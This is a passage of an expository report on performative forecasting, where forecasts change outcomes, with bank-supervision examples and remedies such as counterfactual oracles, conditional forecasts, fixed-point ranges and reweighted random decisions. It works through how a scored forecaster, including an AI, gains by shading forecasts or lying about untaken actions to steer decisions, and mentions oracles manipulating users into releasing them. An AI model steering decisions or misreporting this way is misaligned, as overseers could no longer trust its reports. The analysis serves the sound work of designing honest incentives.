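If a is below 1, the report is also within a/(2(1 − a)) of the self-consistent forecast. In the worked example, the two limits are 10 and 12.5 points, and the actual distances are 5.3 and 6.7. Oesterheld and colleagues found that for straight-line reactions with a up to 0.5, some choice of s reaches the limits exactly.

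The second limit becomes useless as *a* approaches 1, because the forecaster can then move the outcome a long way and still be nearly right. Suppose the true chance of a bank run is 80% after any announcement of 80% or more, and falls by 0.97 points for every point that the announcement is below 80%. The only self-consistent forecast is 80%, with an expected loss of 0.16. Announcing 0% lowers the true chance to 2.4% and the expected loss to 0.024. An auditor would find an error of only 2.4 points, although the forecaster's choice of announcement had lowered the chance of a run by 77.6 points.

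#### The logarithmic score

The most practical alternative to the Brier loss is the *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is also strictly proper, and language models already learn to predict text with a version of it. Under this score the error is at most about 0.22a, less than half the limit for the Brier loss. In the worked example, the forecaster would report 24.8%, and the true risk would be 29.0%.

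The difference is greater for rare events, because the logarithmic score gives a forecaster that announces 0% an infinite penalty if the event happens. If *a* is still 0.2 and two banks have self-consistent risks of 1% and 10%, the Brier loss rewards a report of 0% for both, while the logarithmic score rewards reports of about 0.4% and 6.1%. Both of these reports are too low, but the supervisor can see which bank is in more danger. Since most banks are unlikely to fail in any given year, this is a good reason for a supervisor to prefer the logarithmic score.

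#### Making the error as small as the operator likes

For a yes-or-no question, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an operator who knows the maximum strength of influence can choose a score that makes the error as small as desired. Their rule uses g(p) = e^(Kp), where the operator sets the constant K. Then g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most a/K. To keep the error within one percentage point when a is 0.2, K has to be at least 20.

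However, this score penalizes equal errors very unequally. With K at 20, the penalty for a small error near 70% is about 3,000 times the penalty for an equal error near 30%. Training a model on this score would do little to teach it to distinguish a 25% risk from a 35% one. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, for any proper score that guarantees a small error, this inequality grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks or the possible influence grows.

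It also grows with the range of probabilities that matter. If every bank's risk lies between 0% and 10%, the costs at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of only about seven when K is 20. So the rule may be usable for a narrow class of questions, though an error of one percentage point is serious for a bank with a 2% risk.

The exponential score can also make steering worse. The newspaper's self-consistent forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier loss, but the exponential score is far higher at 90%, so it would reward the newspaper for causing a bank run while reporting almost honestly. Reversing the rule, so that the stakes are highest near 0%, would favour the 10% forecast. The operator would then be using the score to choose an outcome as well as to reward accuracy.

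#### Penalties for misreporting

Chan instead considers adding a fine for misreporting, which an auditor sometimes catches. The expected fine grows with the square of the misreport. If it is (p − s)² in the worked example, the best report rises from 23.3% to 27.5%. A larger fine would bring the report closer to 30%, but no fine of this kind would make it exactly 30%, because the forecaster gains more from a very small misreport than it expects to lose in fines.

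Paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying on the fine alone restores honesty, because the forecaster then gains nothing from an accurate score. For a human expert, this resembles a salary with occasional inspections. Chan doubts that it would work for an algorithm, which has no salary to lose. The auditor would also need to know the true probability to set the fine, and an operator who could calculate that reliably would hardly need the forecaster.

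### Questions with more than two outcomes

A supervisor may want to know whether a bank will survive independently, be sold or fail. With three or more outcomes like these, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any given strength of influence, no proper score can guarantee an error as small as the operator likes. When influence is weak, the smallest limit on error that any score can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the influence.

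With two outcomes, a report can only move towards one or the other, but with three it can also move sideways, between forecasts that would earn an honest forecaster the same expected score. A small sideways error lowers the expected score very little, and under some reaction functions it shifts the true probabilities towards a more predictable mix. For instance, a forecaster might misstate how likely a company's sale is compared with its failure because investors' reaction makes its survival more certain. A steeper score cannot prevent this, because it is always flat in some direction.

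With a at 0.2, the impossibility proof guarantees a minimum error of only about a quarter of a percentage point. The true minimum could be higher, but the theorem alone does not rule out a score that is good enough in practice.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five outcomes under a Brier score to see how large the errors might typically be. They drew 1,000 straight-line reaction functions at random and calculated the best-scoring report for each, except in 52 cases where the calculation took too long. In the remaining 948, the report was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the straight-line distance across all five probabilities. Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.100, and moving about eleven gives 0.152.

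Half the reports were within 0.076 of the truth, so some large errors raised the average. The position of the self-consistent forecast predicted the error somewhat better than the strength of influence did. Errors tended to be larger when the self-consistent forecast favoured some outcomes over others, as it usually would for a bank.

These averages come from randomly drawn reaction functions, and nobody knows whether real depositors or supervisors behave like them. The simulated influence was strong, averaging about 0.56. For a strength of 0.2, the line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results gives an error of only about 0.015. They also assumed that the forecaster had an exact model of the reaction function and optimized only its score. The simulation therefore measures how far the score pulls forecasts from the truth in made-up cases. It shows that large errors can occur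 without an unusual reaction function.

### When the forecaster is unsure how people will react

For a yes-or-no question under the Brier loss, a forecaster's uncertainty about what the supervisor will do does not change how much it shades its forecast. For any given report, the expected loss changes linearly with the true probability, so only the average reaction matters. Keeping the supervisor's plans secret therefore leaves the incentive to shade unchanged, as long as the forecaster's guess about the reaction is right on average.

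The result is different for forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's inflation or a bank's losses. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) models a forecaster that tries to minimise its squared error and a central bank that uses the forecast to push inflation towards a target. In the model, inflation is the underlying rate plus the effect of the central bank's action plus unpredictable noise. If the forecaster knows how strongly the central bank will react, it allows for the reaction in full and reports honestly. Its forecast can change the level of inflation but not how much inflation varies, so it cannot make inflation more predictable by shading the forecast.

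If the forecaster does not know how strongly the bank will react, a more alarming forecast makes inflation harder to predict, because a larger response is also a more uncertain one. The forecaster then scores best by announcing a number closer to the bank's target than the inflation it expects. Suppose the target is 2% and inflation would be 5% without any action. The bank closes half the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the fraction it closes. The forecaster expects inflation of 3.5% but announces 3.2%. If inflation would be below the target without any action, the forecaster announces a number that is too high.

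The central bank in this model knows about the shading and corrects for it, so it still learns the underlying rate exactly. That correction keeps the forecaster from reporting honestly. If the forecaster announced its honest forecast of 3.5%, the bank would conclude that underlying inflation was 5.75% and react too strongly. If the forecaster could commit to honest forecasts and the bank interpreted them correctly, the forecaster's expected error would be smaller and the bank would learn the same underlying rate.

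Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare the model with inflation forecasts by staff of the US Federal Reserve, whose policy committee uses them to set interest rates. The forecasts were too high for years at a time and too low in other periods. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, when the forecast was one percentage point higher, actual inflation tended to be about one point higher too. By the mid-2000s the relationship had turned negative, and later it nearly disappeared. Economists have usually explained such patterns by saying that forecasters were irrational or disliked errors in one direction more than the other.

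The model can produce both patterns, but it can produce almost any relationship between forecasts and inflation if its two main parameters are free to change. The match is therefore weak evidence that Federal Reserve staff shaded their forecasts, and Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu do not claim it is the only explanation. The staff also start from an assumed path for interest rates, so they may not fully anticipate the committee's reaction. The model does show that a forecast can be biased even if the forecaster is neither biased nor incompetent. It also suggests that, for forecasts of quantities, the decision maker could remedy the bias by telling the forecaster how it will respond.

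### Estimating the strength of influence

An operator can't usually find *a* by comparing past forecasts with past outcomes. Banks with high forecasts of failure do fail more often, but they would even if nobody read the forecasts, because the forecaster was responding to signs of real weakness. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that if the same information always produces the same forecast, the data alone cannot separate the forecast's effect on the outcome from the effect of that information. In their simulations of this situation with census data, adding the forecast as an input to a new model made its predictions worse.

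The operator can solve this problem by adding a small random amount to each announced forecast, recording that amount, and checking whether outcomes vary with it. An AI forecaster makes this easy, because repeated runs on the same question usually give slightly different answers and the operator can choose at random which to announce. Either way, the operator needs to record what people actually saw.

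However, the supervisor would need many forecasts. If it randomly raised or lowered forecasts of around 30% by five points, and a were 0.2, the failure rates of the two groups would differ by only two points. The supervisor would need about 8,400 forecasts in total for that difference to reach twice its standard error. It would also be knowingly misinforming people about thousands of banks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues raise a similar objection to the idea of lenders randomising credit scores.

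Estimating the influence in two steps is more practical. The first step is to estimate how much a higher forecast changes the chance that somebody acts, and the second is to estimate how much the action changes the risk. Multiplying the two numbers gives *a*. A supervisor that keeps its forecasts private can get the first number from its own rules. For the second, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that randomness in the decision can replace randomness in the forecast. A supervisor without enough inspectors could, for example, choose by lot which of several similar banks to inspect. If the forecasts are public, deposit withdrawals are a better measure than failures, because withdrawals happen at every bank and respond within days.

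A threshold also provides some evidence. If the supervisor acts on every forecast of 20% or more, it can compare banks just above the threshold with banks just below it. This works only if the two groups are otherwise alike, so a forecaster that shades its forecasts to push particular banks over the threshold would spoil the comparison.

If none of this is possible, an upper limit on a, the strength of influence, is still useful. A supervisor who is confident that a never exceeds 0.1 can also be confident that shading the forecast for a better score causes an error of at most five percentage points under the Brier loss, or about 2.2 under the logarithmic score.

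### Reactions that do not follow a straight line

An estimate of *a* describes the reaction only near forecasts that people have already seen. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise changing a forecasting model in small steps and measuring again after each one, instead of extrapolating to very different forecasts.

Extrapolating from the newspaper's reaction function near its 10% forecast gives the wrong best report. Near 10%, the true chance of a run moves by 0.4 percentage points for each point announced. If the whole function were a line with that slope, the best report would be 0%, and the true chance would then be 6%. On the actual curve, the best report near 10% is about 3%, but the best overall is 100%. No experiment with forecasts near 10% would have revealed that overall best. When the reaction function is curved, the operator has to calculate the expected loss for every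 possible announcement.

The supervisor's gradual rescue rule has the same problem. Between forecasts of 15% and 25%, each extra point makes a rescue ten points more likely. A rescue lowers the risk of failure by 35 points, so a is −3.5. The self-consistent forecast of 20.6% has an expected loss of 0.163. Announcing 25% guarantees the rescue and lowers the expected loss to 0.088, even though the true risk is then only 5%. The gradual rule makes an honest forecast possible, but it also gives the forecaster a strong reason to overstate the risk by 20 points.

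A supervisor can weaken that incentive by reacting less sharply. If the chance of a rescue equalled the forecast, a would be −0.35. The best report would be 33.8% and the true risk 28.2%, an error of less than six points. But the supervisor would then rescue only about a third of such banks, and many more would fail.

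## Choosing the question to put to the forecaster

Even if the score or the rescue rule changes, the answer to "How likely is this bank to fail?" still depends on what people do when they hear it. A different question can remove some of that dependence. The supervisor could ask for the risk if nobody reads the forecast, the risk under each action it could take, a number that will still be right after publication, or a range of numbers. These questions can have very different answers for the same bank on the same day.

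### The risk if nobody reads the forecast

A *counterfactual question* asks what would happen if nobody read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a way to reward honest answers to it. They had in mind a far more capable system that might manipulate its users into releasing it, but a bank supervisor could follow the same steps:

1. The forecaster reports a probability without knowing whether anyone will see it.
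2. A random draw hides a small share of the reports, say one in twenty.
3. If the draw hides a report, nobody ever reads it. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule.
4. If the draw does not hide the report, the forecaster gets a score of zero whatever happens, and its session ends. Only then does the supervisor read the report.

The forecaster earns a score only from reports that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. It scores best by reporting the true probability of failure in cases where the report stays hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram in which the outcome that follows a published report has no path to the score.

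The draw has to be random. If the supervisor hid only the reports on banks it wasn't worried about, the forecaster would learn only about safe banks. The forecaster also must not be able to guess which reports will stay hidden, because it has no reason to be accurate about the others.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Hidden forecasts did not affect profits. If a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from the hidden cases, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because publication changed the profits. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The only published forecast that would come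 true for this company is 10.5.

Hiding forecasts from a supervisor can leave banks at greater risk of failure. Suppose that reading a forecast would have led the supervisor to rescue a bank, cutting its risk of failure from 40% to 5%. Hiding one such forecast in twenty raises the average risk across these banks by 1.75 percentage points. A supervisor that asked about each of 40 banks once a year would also get only two scored forecasts a year.

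*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the forecast is hidden only inside the world model that the system uses to work out its answer. The supervisor then never has to miss a warning, but also has no outcomes from unread forecasts to check the answers against.

The procedure has two other limits. First, somebody must be able to observe the outcome when the forecast is hidden. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors also try the treatment in cases where the forecast is hidden. Similarly, a supervisor can use this method to ask whether a rescue would save a bank only if it also rescues banks whose forecasts it has not seen.

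The supervisor also must not put the same question to another forecaster after a report is hidden. If it does, the first forecaster will predict what happens when the supervisor has read the second one's answer. This rule is hard to keep when a forecast costs a few dollars and AI forecasters tend to agree. Even if the supervisor doesn't buy a second forecast, it can't stop depositors from buying one.

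#### Whether the answer describes the right world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking the forecaster what would happen if nobody read its answer. Once the supervisor reads the answer, that assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer then describes a situation they are no longer in. He thinks people consult a forecaster to be influenced by its answers, so he doesn't consider that influence a fault to remove.

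The objection is decisive for an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn, but it matters less when the forecast serves as a warning. A supervisor that learns a bank faces a 40% risk if nobody reads the forecast has a good reason to step in, and will be glad if the forecast then turns out wrong.

A more practical problem is that people would still make decisions if no one read the forecast. Suppose the supervisor's own examiners would spot and rescue half of the banks in this condition without any forecast. The correct answer to the counterfactual question is then 22.5%, the average of 40% without a rescue and 5% with one. A supervisor that took this for the risk of doing nothing would badly underestimate that risk, and the better its examiners were, the safer the bank would appear.

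### The risk under each action

A *conditional forecast* avoids this by giving a separate probability for each action. For this bank, the forecast is a 40% chance of failure without a rescue and a 5% chance with one. Both numbers are right whatever the supervisor decides, whereas no single forecast could be accurate under the supervisor's 20% threshold.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij work out when this succeeds. They call an outcome *forecast-invariant* if, for any given action, its probability is the same whatever the forecast was. Exactly one conditional forecast is then correct. An outcome is sure to be forecast-invariant if the forecast affects it only through the action and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome.

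They also prove a converse for an operator who knows which things can affect which, but not how strongly. If the forecast and the outcome could still be connected after the action is fixed, some pattern of reactions consistent with that knowledge leaves no correct forecast. A correct forecast might still exist in a particular case, but the operator could not count on it.

Their example is a forecast of Covid-19 cases. Policy makers order social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any single probability the forecaster reports is then wrong, as it was under the supervisor's threshold. If the forecaster instead reports a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it, the policy makers choose distancing and both numbers are correct.

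The first condition fails for the bank if the forecast leaks, because depositors may then withdraw their money whether or not the supervisor acts. The forecast could then affect the outcome even if it didn't change the supervisor's decision. Keeping conditional forecasts private is simpler than also making them conditional on withdrawals, for example by giving the risk of failure with a rescue and heavy withdrawals. To use a forecast like that, the supervisor would need to know how likely heavy withdrawals are, which again depends on the forecast.

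Conditional questions have other drawbacks. AI forecasters have done worse on them than on ordinary questions. Only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome, which gives the forecaster an incentive to lie about the others.

### When the choice of action is itself a clue

The second condition, that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, is harder to meet. Suppose a group of banks look alike to the forecaster, but half are sound and half are weak, and the supervisor's examiners can tell them apart. A rescue halves the risk for either kind.

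| | Chance of failure without a rescue | Chance of failure with a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Sound bank | 4% | 2% |
| Hollow bank | 60% | 30% |
| Either kind, if a lottery decides on rescues | 32% | 16% |
| Either kind, if the supervisor rescues only hollow banks | 4% | 30% |

The third row gives the probability of failure if somebody *imposed* each action, which statisticians write as P(failure | do(rescue)) for a rescue. The last row gives the probability of failure given that the supervisor *chose* the action, or P(failure | rescue). A forecaster that cannot see the examiners' findings would be correct to report 4% if asked about banks that the supervisor chose to leave alone, and 30% if asked about banks that it chose to rescue.

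A supervisor that mistook these numbers for the effect of a rescue would conclude that rescues cause failures. If it then stopped rescuing banks, 32% of them would fail, rather than the 4% forecast. Each bank's risk of failing without a rescue would be the same as before, but the forecast would have changed which banks go without one, and therefore the failure rate of that group.

#### The dispute over conditional markets

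Most debate about this problem has concerned *futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions with conditional betting markets. For example, a company could open one market on its share price if it dismisses its chief executive and another on the price if it doesn't, then cancel the bets in the market whose condition is not met.

Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such markets estimate the wrong probability. In one example, traders buy contracts on two coins. Only the coin whose contract has the higher price is flipped, and that contract pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B's contract if they expect somebody to find out which kind of coin it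 is before the market closes. If B turns out to always land tails, its contract's price will drop, B won't be flipped, and traders who bet on it will get their money back.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the market cancels bets below some price. Two traders who agree about every case in which the bet goes ahead would bid the same amount, even if they disagree about the cases in which the market cancels it, and so about how likely the coin is to land heads. Dynomight still thinks conditional markets are useful, but only in the way that a correlation in medical records is.

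In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in the coin example are badly biased. Someone had already run the example as a real market, revealing coin B's type a day before the close. Before the reveal, traders bid B well above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the close.

Hanson's defence is that the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set prices and before somebody decides. A decision maker can avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, the decision maker can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

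*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that the bias survives even when the market makes the decision. In one example, which is close to the supervisor's problem, a market decides whether to approve a bailout. Approval would show that traders as a group expect a crisis. Each trader knows only part of what the others know, so each treats approval as bad news and predicts a weaker economy under a bailout. The market could therefore reject a bailout that would help. The essay offers little evidence that this happens in practice. Its main case is a set of markets at Ford in which traders overvalued many proposed car features, but Ford may have cancelled some of those bets instead of settling them.

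#### What a supervisor can do about it

Both sides agree that choosing some actions at random would reveal the effect of a decision, but they disagree about how to use this randomization. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes a market would otherwise have approved, and expects this to give good estimates of what happens without the change.

It would not be enough for the supervisor. If a lottery blocked 5% of its rescues, hollow banks would still make up less than 5% of the banks without a rescue, and the failure rate in that group would rise only from 4% to 6.7%. The supervisor would have to ask specifically about banks that it had chosen to rescue but the lottery had excluded. Of those, 60% would fail, compared with 30% of the banks it did rescue, and the difference is the true effect of a rescue on a hollow bank. But few supervisors could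 defend leaving a bank with a 60% risk of failure to get better forecasts.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* raises a different objection to bets that count only when a lottery makes the decision. If officials still follow the prices the rest of the time, a rich trader can push a price up at little risk. In the essay's example, a contractor is bidding for government work, 1% of decisions are made at random, and officials choose the option with the highest market price in 80% of the others. The contractor could bet up to about 160 times the contract's value to distort the prices before expecting to lose money.

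Hanson's first remedy is easier for a supervisor to apply than for a market. The supervisor can give the forecaster the examiners' files, ask just before deciding, and base the decision only on information the forecaster has seen. A forecaster that knows the bank is hollow will report 60% and 30%, which are right whether the action was chosen or imposed. Using one forecaster with the whole file also removes the problem of traders guessing what others know. The supervisor would have to be willing to share confidential findings with an AI system, perhaps one run by an outside company.

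The forecaster may still have learned from misleading history. Past supervisors mostly rescued weak banks, and public records often leave out what those supervisors knew at the time. A forecaster trained on those records could learn that rescued banks tend to fail. The supervisor can make its question clearer by asking what would happen if a lottery imposed a rescue, but the forecaster would still lack the information missing from the records.

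### A number that stays right after publication

Sometimes the user of a forecast does not control the action that affects the outcome. A newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run cannot decide whether its readers withdraw their money, and printing a separate forecast for every possible number of withdrawals makes little sense. Its readers want a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still accurate after they react to it.

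In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor answers hypothetical questions, such as how likely a run would be if the newspaper announced 10%, 11% or 12%. Separate code, called the Scaffold, chooses the number to announce by looking for one that matches the Predictor's answer for that announcement. If several match, the code chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the least predicted harm. Under that criterion, the newspaper would print 10% rather than 90%.

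If no forecast is self-consistent, the code can choose the forecast with the smallest error. For the supervisor with a threshold at 20%, this is a forecast of exactly 20%, which leads to a rescue and a true risk of 5%. That forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points, but every forecast below the threshold is wrong by more than 20 points.

Choosing the 10% forecast because it prevents a bank run is steering under the definition used here, but in this case people wrote down the reason in advance and can object to it. Few would object to preventing a run, but other cases would be harder. A low forecast might protect a bank's depositors while encouraging investors to buy shares in a company that is likely to need rescuing, and somebody would have to decide whose interests come first.

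The arrangement also depends on the Predictor's answers to the hypothetical questions. If the Predictor wrongly reported that announcing 10% would lead to a 20% chance of a run, the code would reject that announcement and might settle on a worse one. An auditor could confirm that the code followed its rule, but could check only the published forecast against an outcome. Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence-invariant training to make the Predictor's answers honest.

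A self-consistent forecast, even when it is unique, is not much use to a supervisor deciding whether to rescue the bank. The 20.6% forecast under the gradual rescue rule already assumes a certain chance of a rescue.

### A range instead of a number

Heitzig accepts that readers should react to the forecast, but does not want anyone to choose between self-consistent answers during forecasting. A capable system could learn to use that choice for its own ends. He proposes that the forecaster report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. For a simple question, the set can be a range.

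Suppose depositors will see a forecast of whether their bank will fail, and the supervisor will not intervene. If the forecaster declines to answer, the chance of failure is 30%, which is the *baseline*. If the forecaster announces a single probability p, the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6p, because alarming forecasts lead depositors to withdraw money.

The range has to include 30%, since that is the chance of failure if the forecaster gives no answer. But telling a reader 30% changes what the reader does and raises the chance to 38%, so the range must also include 38%. Telling the reader 38% raises the chance to 42.8%, and the next steps give 45.7% and 47.4%. These values approach 50%, which is self-consistent because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The answer is therefore the range from 30% to 50%.

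If a reader settles on any number between 30% and 50%, the resulting chance of failure is between 38% and 50%, which is still within the range. The range from 0% to 100% would pass this test too, but it is uninformative, so the rule picks the smallest range that includes the baseline and still contains the chance of failure whichever number in it the reader settles on. Heitzig calls this the *least fixed point*. "Fixed point" means that working out the reactions to the range gives back the same range, and "least" means that it fits inside every other range with this property. He proves that one always exists, even when no single forecast is self-consistent. If nobody reacts to the forecast, the least fixed point is a single number.

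Heitzig also proves that the answer runs from the baseline to a self-consistent forecast, as it does here, if two conditions hold. First, as the announced chance rises, the true chance never falls and never jumps. Second, the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to the individual numbers in it. The second condition could fail if people find a wide range alarming in itself.

In one of his examples, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are each self-consistent. Ambiguity pulls the outcome back towards the baseline of 40%. The smallest set contains every value from 10% to about 26% and some isolated points above that, which would be awkward to report. It also leaves out 80% and 90%.

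That omission can make the answer very sensitive to the baseline. For the newspaper, a baseline of 59% gives a range of 10% to 59%, while a baseline of 61% gives 61% to 90%. The forecaster has no choice between answers, but a two-point error in the estimated baseline would produce a completely different report. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every self-consistent forecast, and under it both baselines give a range of 10% to 90%. This treats the possibilities evenly, but a range that wide gives the newspaper very little to print.

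#### Deciding with a range

A range is enough for a decision when all of it lies on one side of the decision threshold. A range from 30% to 50% is enough for a supervisor whose policy is to act on any risk above 20%, but not for one that acts only above 40%. Heitzig suggests that a safety filter could use the upper end of a range to decide whether to release an answer, withhold it or refer the case to a person. A cautious supervisor with the 40% threshold could likewise act because the risk might be as high as 50%.

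The width of the range comes from the readers' reactions, not from error in the forecast, so it would still run from 30% to 50% if the forecaster knew everything about the bank. Once the forecaster has answered, the risk can no longer be as low as 30%, because any number in the range leads to a risk of at least 38%. If readers work this out and raise the lower end to 38%, the risk becomes at least 42.8%. If all the depositors kept reasoning in this way, the risk would end up at 50%. The range is therefore most useful before publication, when a risk of 30% is still possible.

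It is least useful for the supervisor's own rescue decision. A higher forecast lowers the risk in that case, so Heitzig's simple formula does not apply. With a threshold at 20%, the risk swings between 40% and 5%, as it did under retraining, so the answer is a range from 5% to 40%. The two ends are the conditional forecasts with a rescue (5%) and without one (40%), but the range does not show which is which.

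### Matching the question to the decision

The right question depends on who controls the action through which the forecast would affect the outcome. If the reader controls it, they should ask for the risk under each action. If the reader has not yet identified an action and only wants to know where to look, the counterfactual question is better. If the action belongs to a large audience, the operator needs a self-consistent forecast and a written rule for choosing one when there are several. The operator can fall back on a range if nobody has the authority to choose, or if every forecast in the range would lead to the same decision.

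A supervisor with 40 banks might use more than one of these questions in a year. In January it could ask for each bank's risk if nobody read the forecast, and send its examiners to the five weakest. It would have to remember that a bank may look safe only because the supervisor would probably have rescued it even without the forecast. After the examiners report, on the day it decides whether to rescue any of the banks, it could give the forecaster their files and ask for each bank's risk with and without a rescue.

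If the law required a bank regulator to publish a risk figure for each bank, the regulator could first compare the baseline (the risk of failure if no figure is published) with the self-consistent forecast (the figure that would still be accurate once published). If these were 30% and 50% for a particular bank, publication could add 20 percentage points to its risk of failure. That would be a strong argument for asking parliament to let the regulator keep the figure private.

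## Scoring forecasts of several actions when only one is taken

A supervisor that asks for a forecast under each action can check only the forecast for the action it takes. Suppose it is deciding whether to give a weak bank an emergency loan. Depositors have a 60% chance of getting all their money back with the loan and a 10% chance without it, and the forecaster estimates both probabilities correctly. The supervisor takes the action with the higher forecast chance of full repayment and scores the forecaster by the Brier loss on that forecast.

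An honest forecaster reports that depositors have a 60% chance of getting their money back with the loan and a 10% chance without it. The supervisor makes the loan, and the forecaster expects a scoring loss of 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 5% with the loan and 10% without it, the supervisor withholds the loan and the forecaster expects a scoring loss of 0.09. Nobody tests the false 5%, because the loan is never made. An auditor would find that depositors of unsupported banks get their money back 10% of the time, as the forecaster said.

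Lying lowers the forecaster's expected loss because the better action has the less predictable result. If depositors had a 95% chance of a good outcome with the loan and a 60% chance without it, an honest forecast would have an expected loss of 0.0475, while steering the decision away from the loan would raise it to at least 0.24. So the danger is greatest for actions that help a lot but may still fail, such as most attempts to save a weak bank. In Hudson's medical example, intensive care cuts a patient's risk of dying from 90% to 20%. A forecaster that reports a risk above 90% with intensive care can make the treatment look harmful and reduce its own expected loss from 0.16 to 0.09.

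### Why ordinary scores fail

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in "Decision Rules and Decision Markets" (2010). Their impossibility result assumes a single forecaster, a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast, and a *symmetric* score, meaning one that would not change if outcome labels such as "repaid" and "not repaid" were swapped. The Brier loss and the logarithmic score are both symmetric. Under these assumptions, no score can guarantee that the decision maker takes the best action and receives an honest forecast for it.

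For a yes-or-no outcome, an honest forecaster's expected score under any symmetric, strictly proper rule is lowest when the true chance is 50% and rises as the chance moves toward 0% or 100%. Since 10% is further from 50% than 60% is, every such rule rewards steering the supervisor away from the loan. In Othman and Sandholm's example, one action succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster expects −0.69, while one that reports 20% for the better action, so that the other is chosen, expects −0.56.

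Dropping symmetry helps only partly. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows why no score can give a forecaster a positive reason to be honest about an action that the decision maker never takes. Two forecasters whose beliefs differ only about that action expect the same score from any report. The same report is therefore best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

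Rewarding a forecaster for improving on an earlier forecast doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. A new expert knows that solar's chance is really one third. If she says so, the company chooses wind, whose forecast was already right, and she earns nothing. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, she steers the company to solar, whose forecast was wrong, and earns 0.22 points for correcting it.

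*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, proves more broadly that no ordinary score works for every way in which a decision might respond to a forecast. This result does not assume that the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast. The proof requires only that a slightly wrong forecast of some easy-to-predict outcome scores better than a perfect forecast of some harder one.

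In this broader setting, the forecaster may lie even about the action that the decision maker takes. Suppose the supervisor makes the loan whenever depositors' chance of being repaid without it is below 15%. The forecaster believes that chance is 10% but can report 15%. The supervisor then withholds the loan, and the forecaster expects a loss of 0.0925, far better than the 0.24 it would expect from reporting honestly. This lie leaves some evidence, since the repayment rate will fall five points short of the forecast.

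Each remedy below drops one of these assumptions. The decision maker can choose partly at random, say which outcomes it wants, score groups of similar cases together, or use more than one forecaster.

### Choosing at random and reweighting the scores

Chen and colleagues have the decision maker give every action some chance of being chosen, then divide the score for the chosen action by its chance. Suppose the supervisor takes the action with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. The supervisor multiplies the loss by about 1.05 after taking the first action and by 20 after taking the second. These weights cancel out the chances of scoring each forecast, so the forecaster's expected loss is the same as if the supervisor had tested both forecasts. An honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while one that reports 5% for the loan expects 0.63.

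The reweighting is essential because, with the same lottery but ordinary Brier losses, the honest forecaster would expect a loss of 0.23 and the liar only 0.11. Chen and colleagues compare the supervisor to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that are less likely to be marked unless the assistant gives those questions correspondingly more weight.

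Chen and colleagues also prove a converse for decisions informed by several forecasters in a market. Every action must have a positive probability, and the score must divide by that probability in essentially this way. With a single forecaster there are exceptions, but only for isolated reports. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) derives the formula for a single forecaster from a general theorem about truthful reporting. It also shows that the formula still holds if the decision maker can rule out some of the forecaster's possible beliefs in advance, so knowing more about the forecaster doesn't remove the need for the division.

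To get honest forecasts, the supervisor has to accept worse decisions, which lower depositors' average chance of repayment from 60% to 57.5%. Using the lottery less often reduces this loss but increases the weights. If the supervisor takes the worse action only 1% of the time, the chance of repayment is 59.5%, but the supervisor has to multiply some scores by 100.

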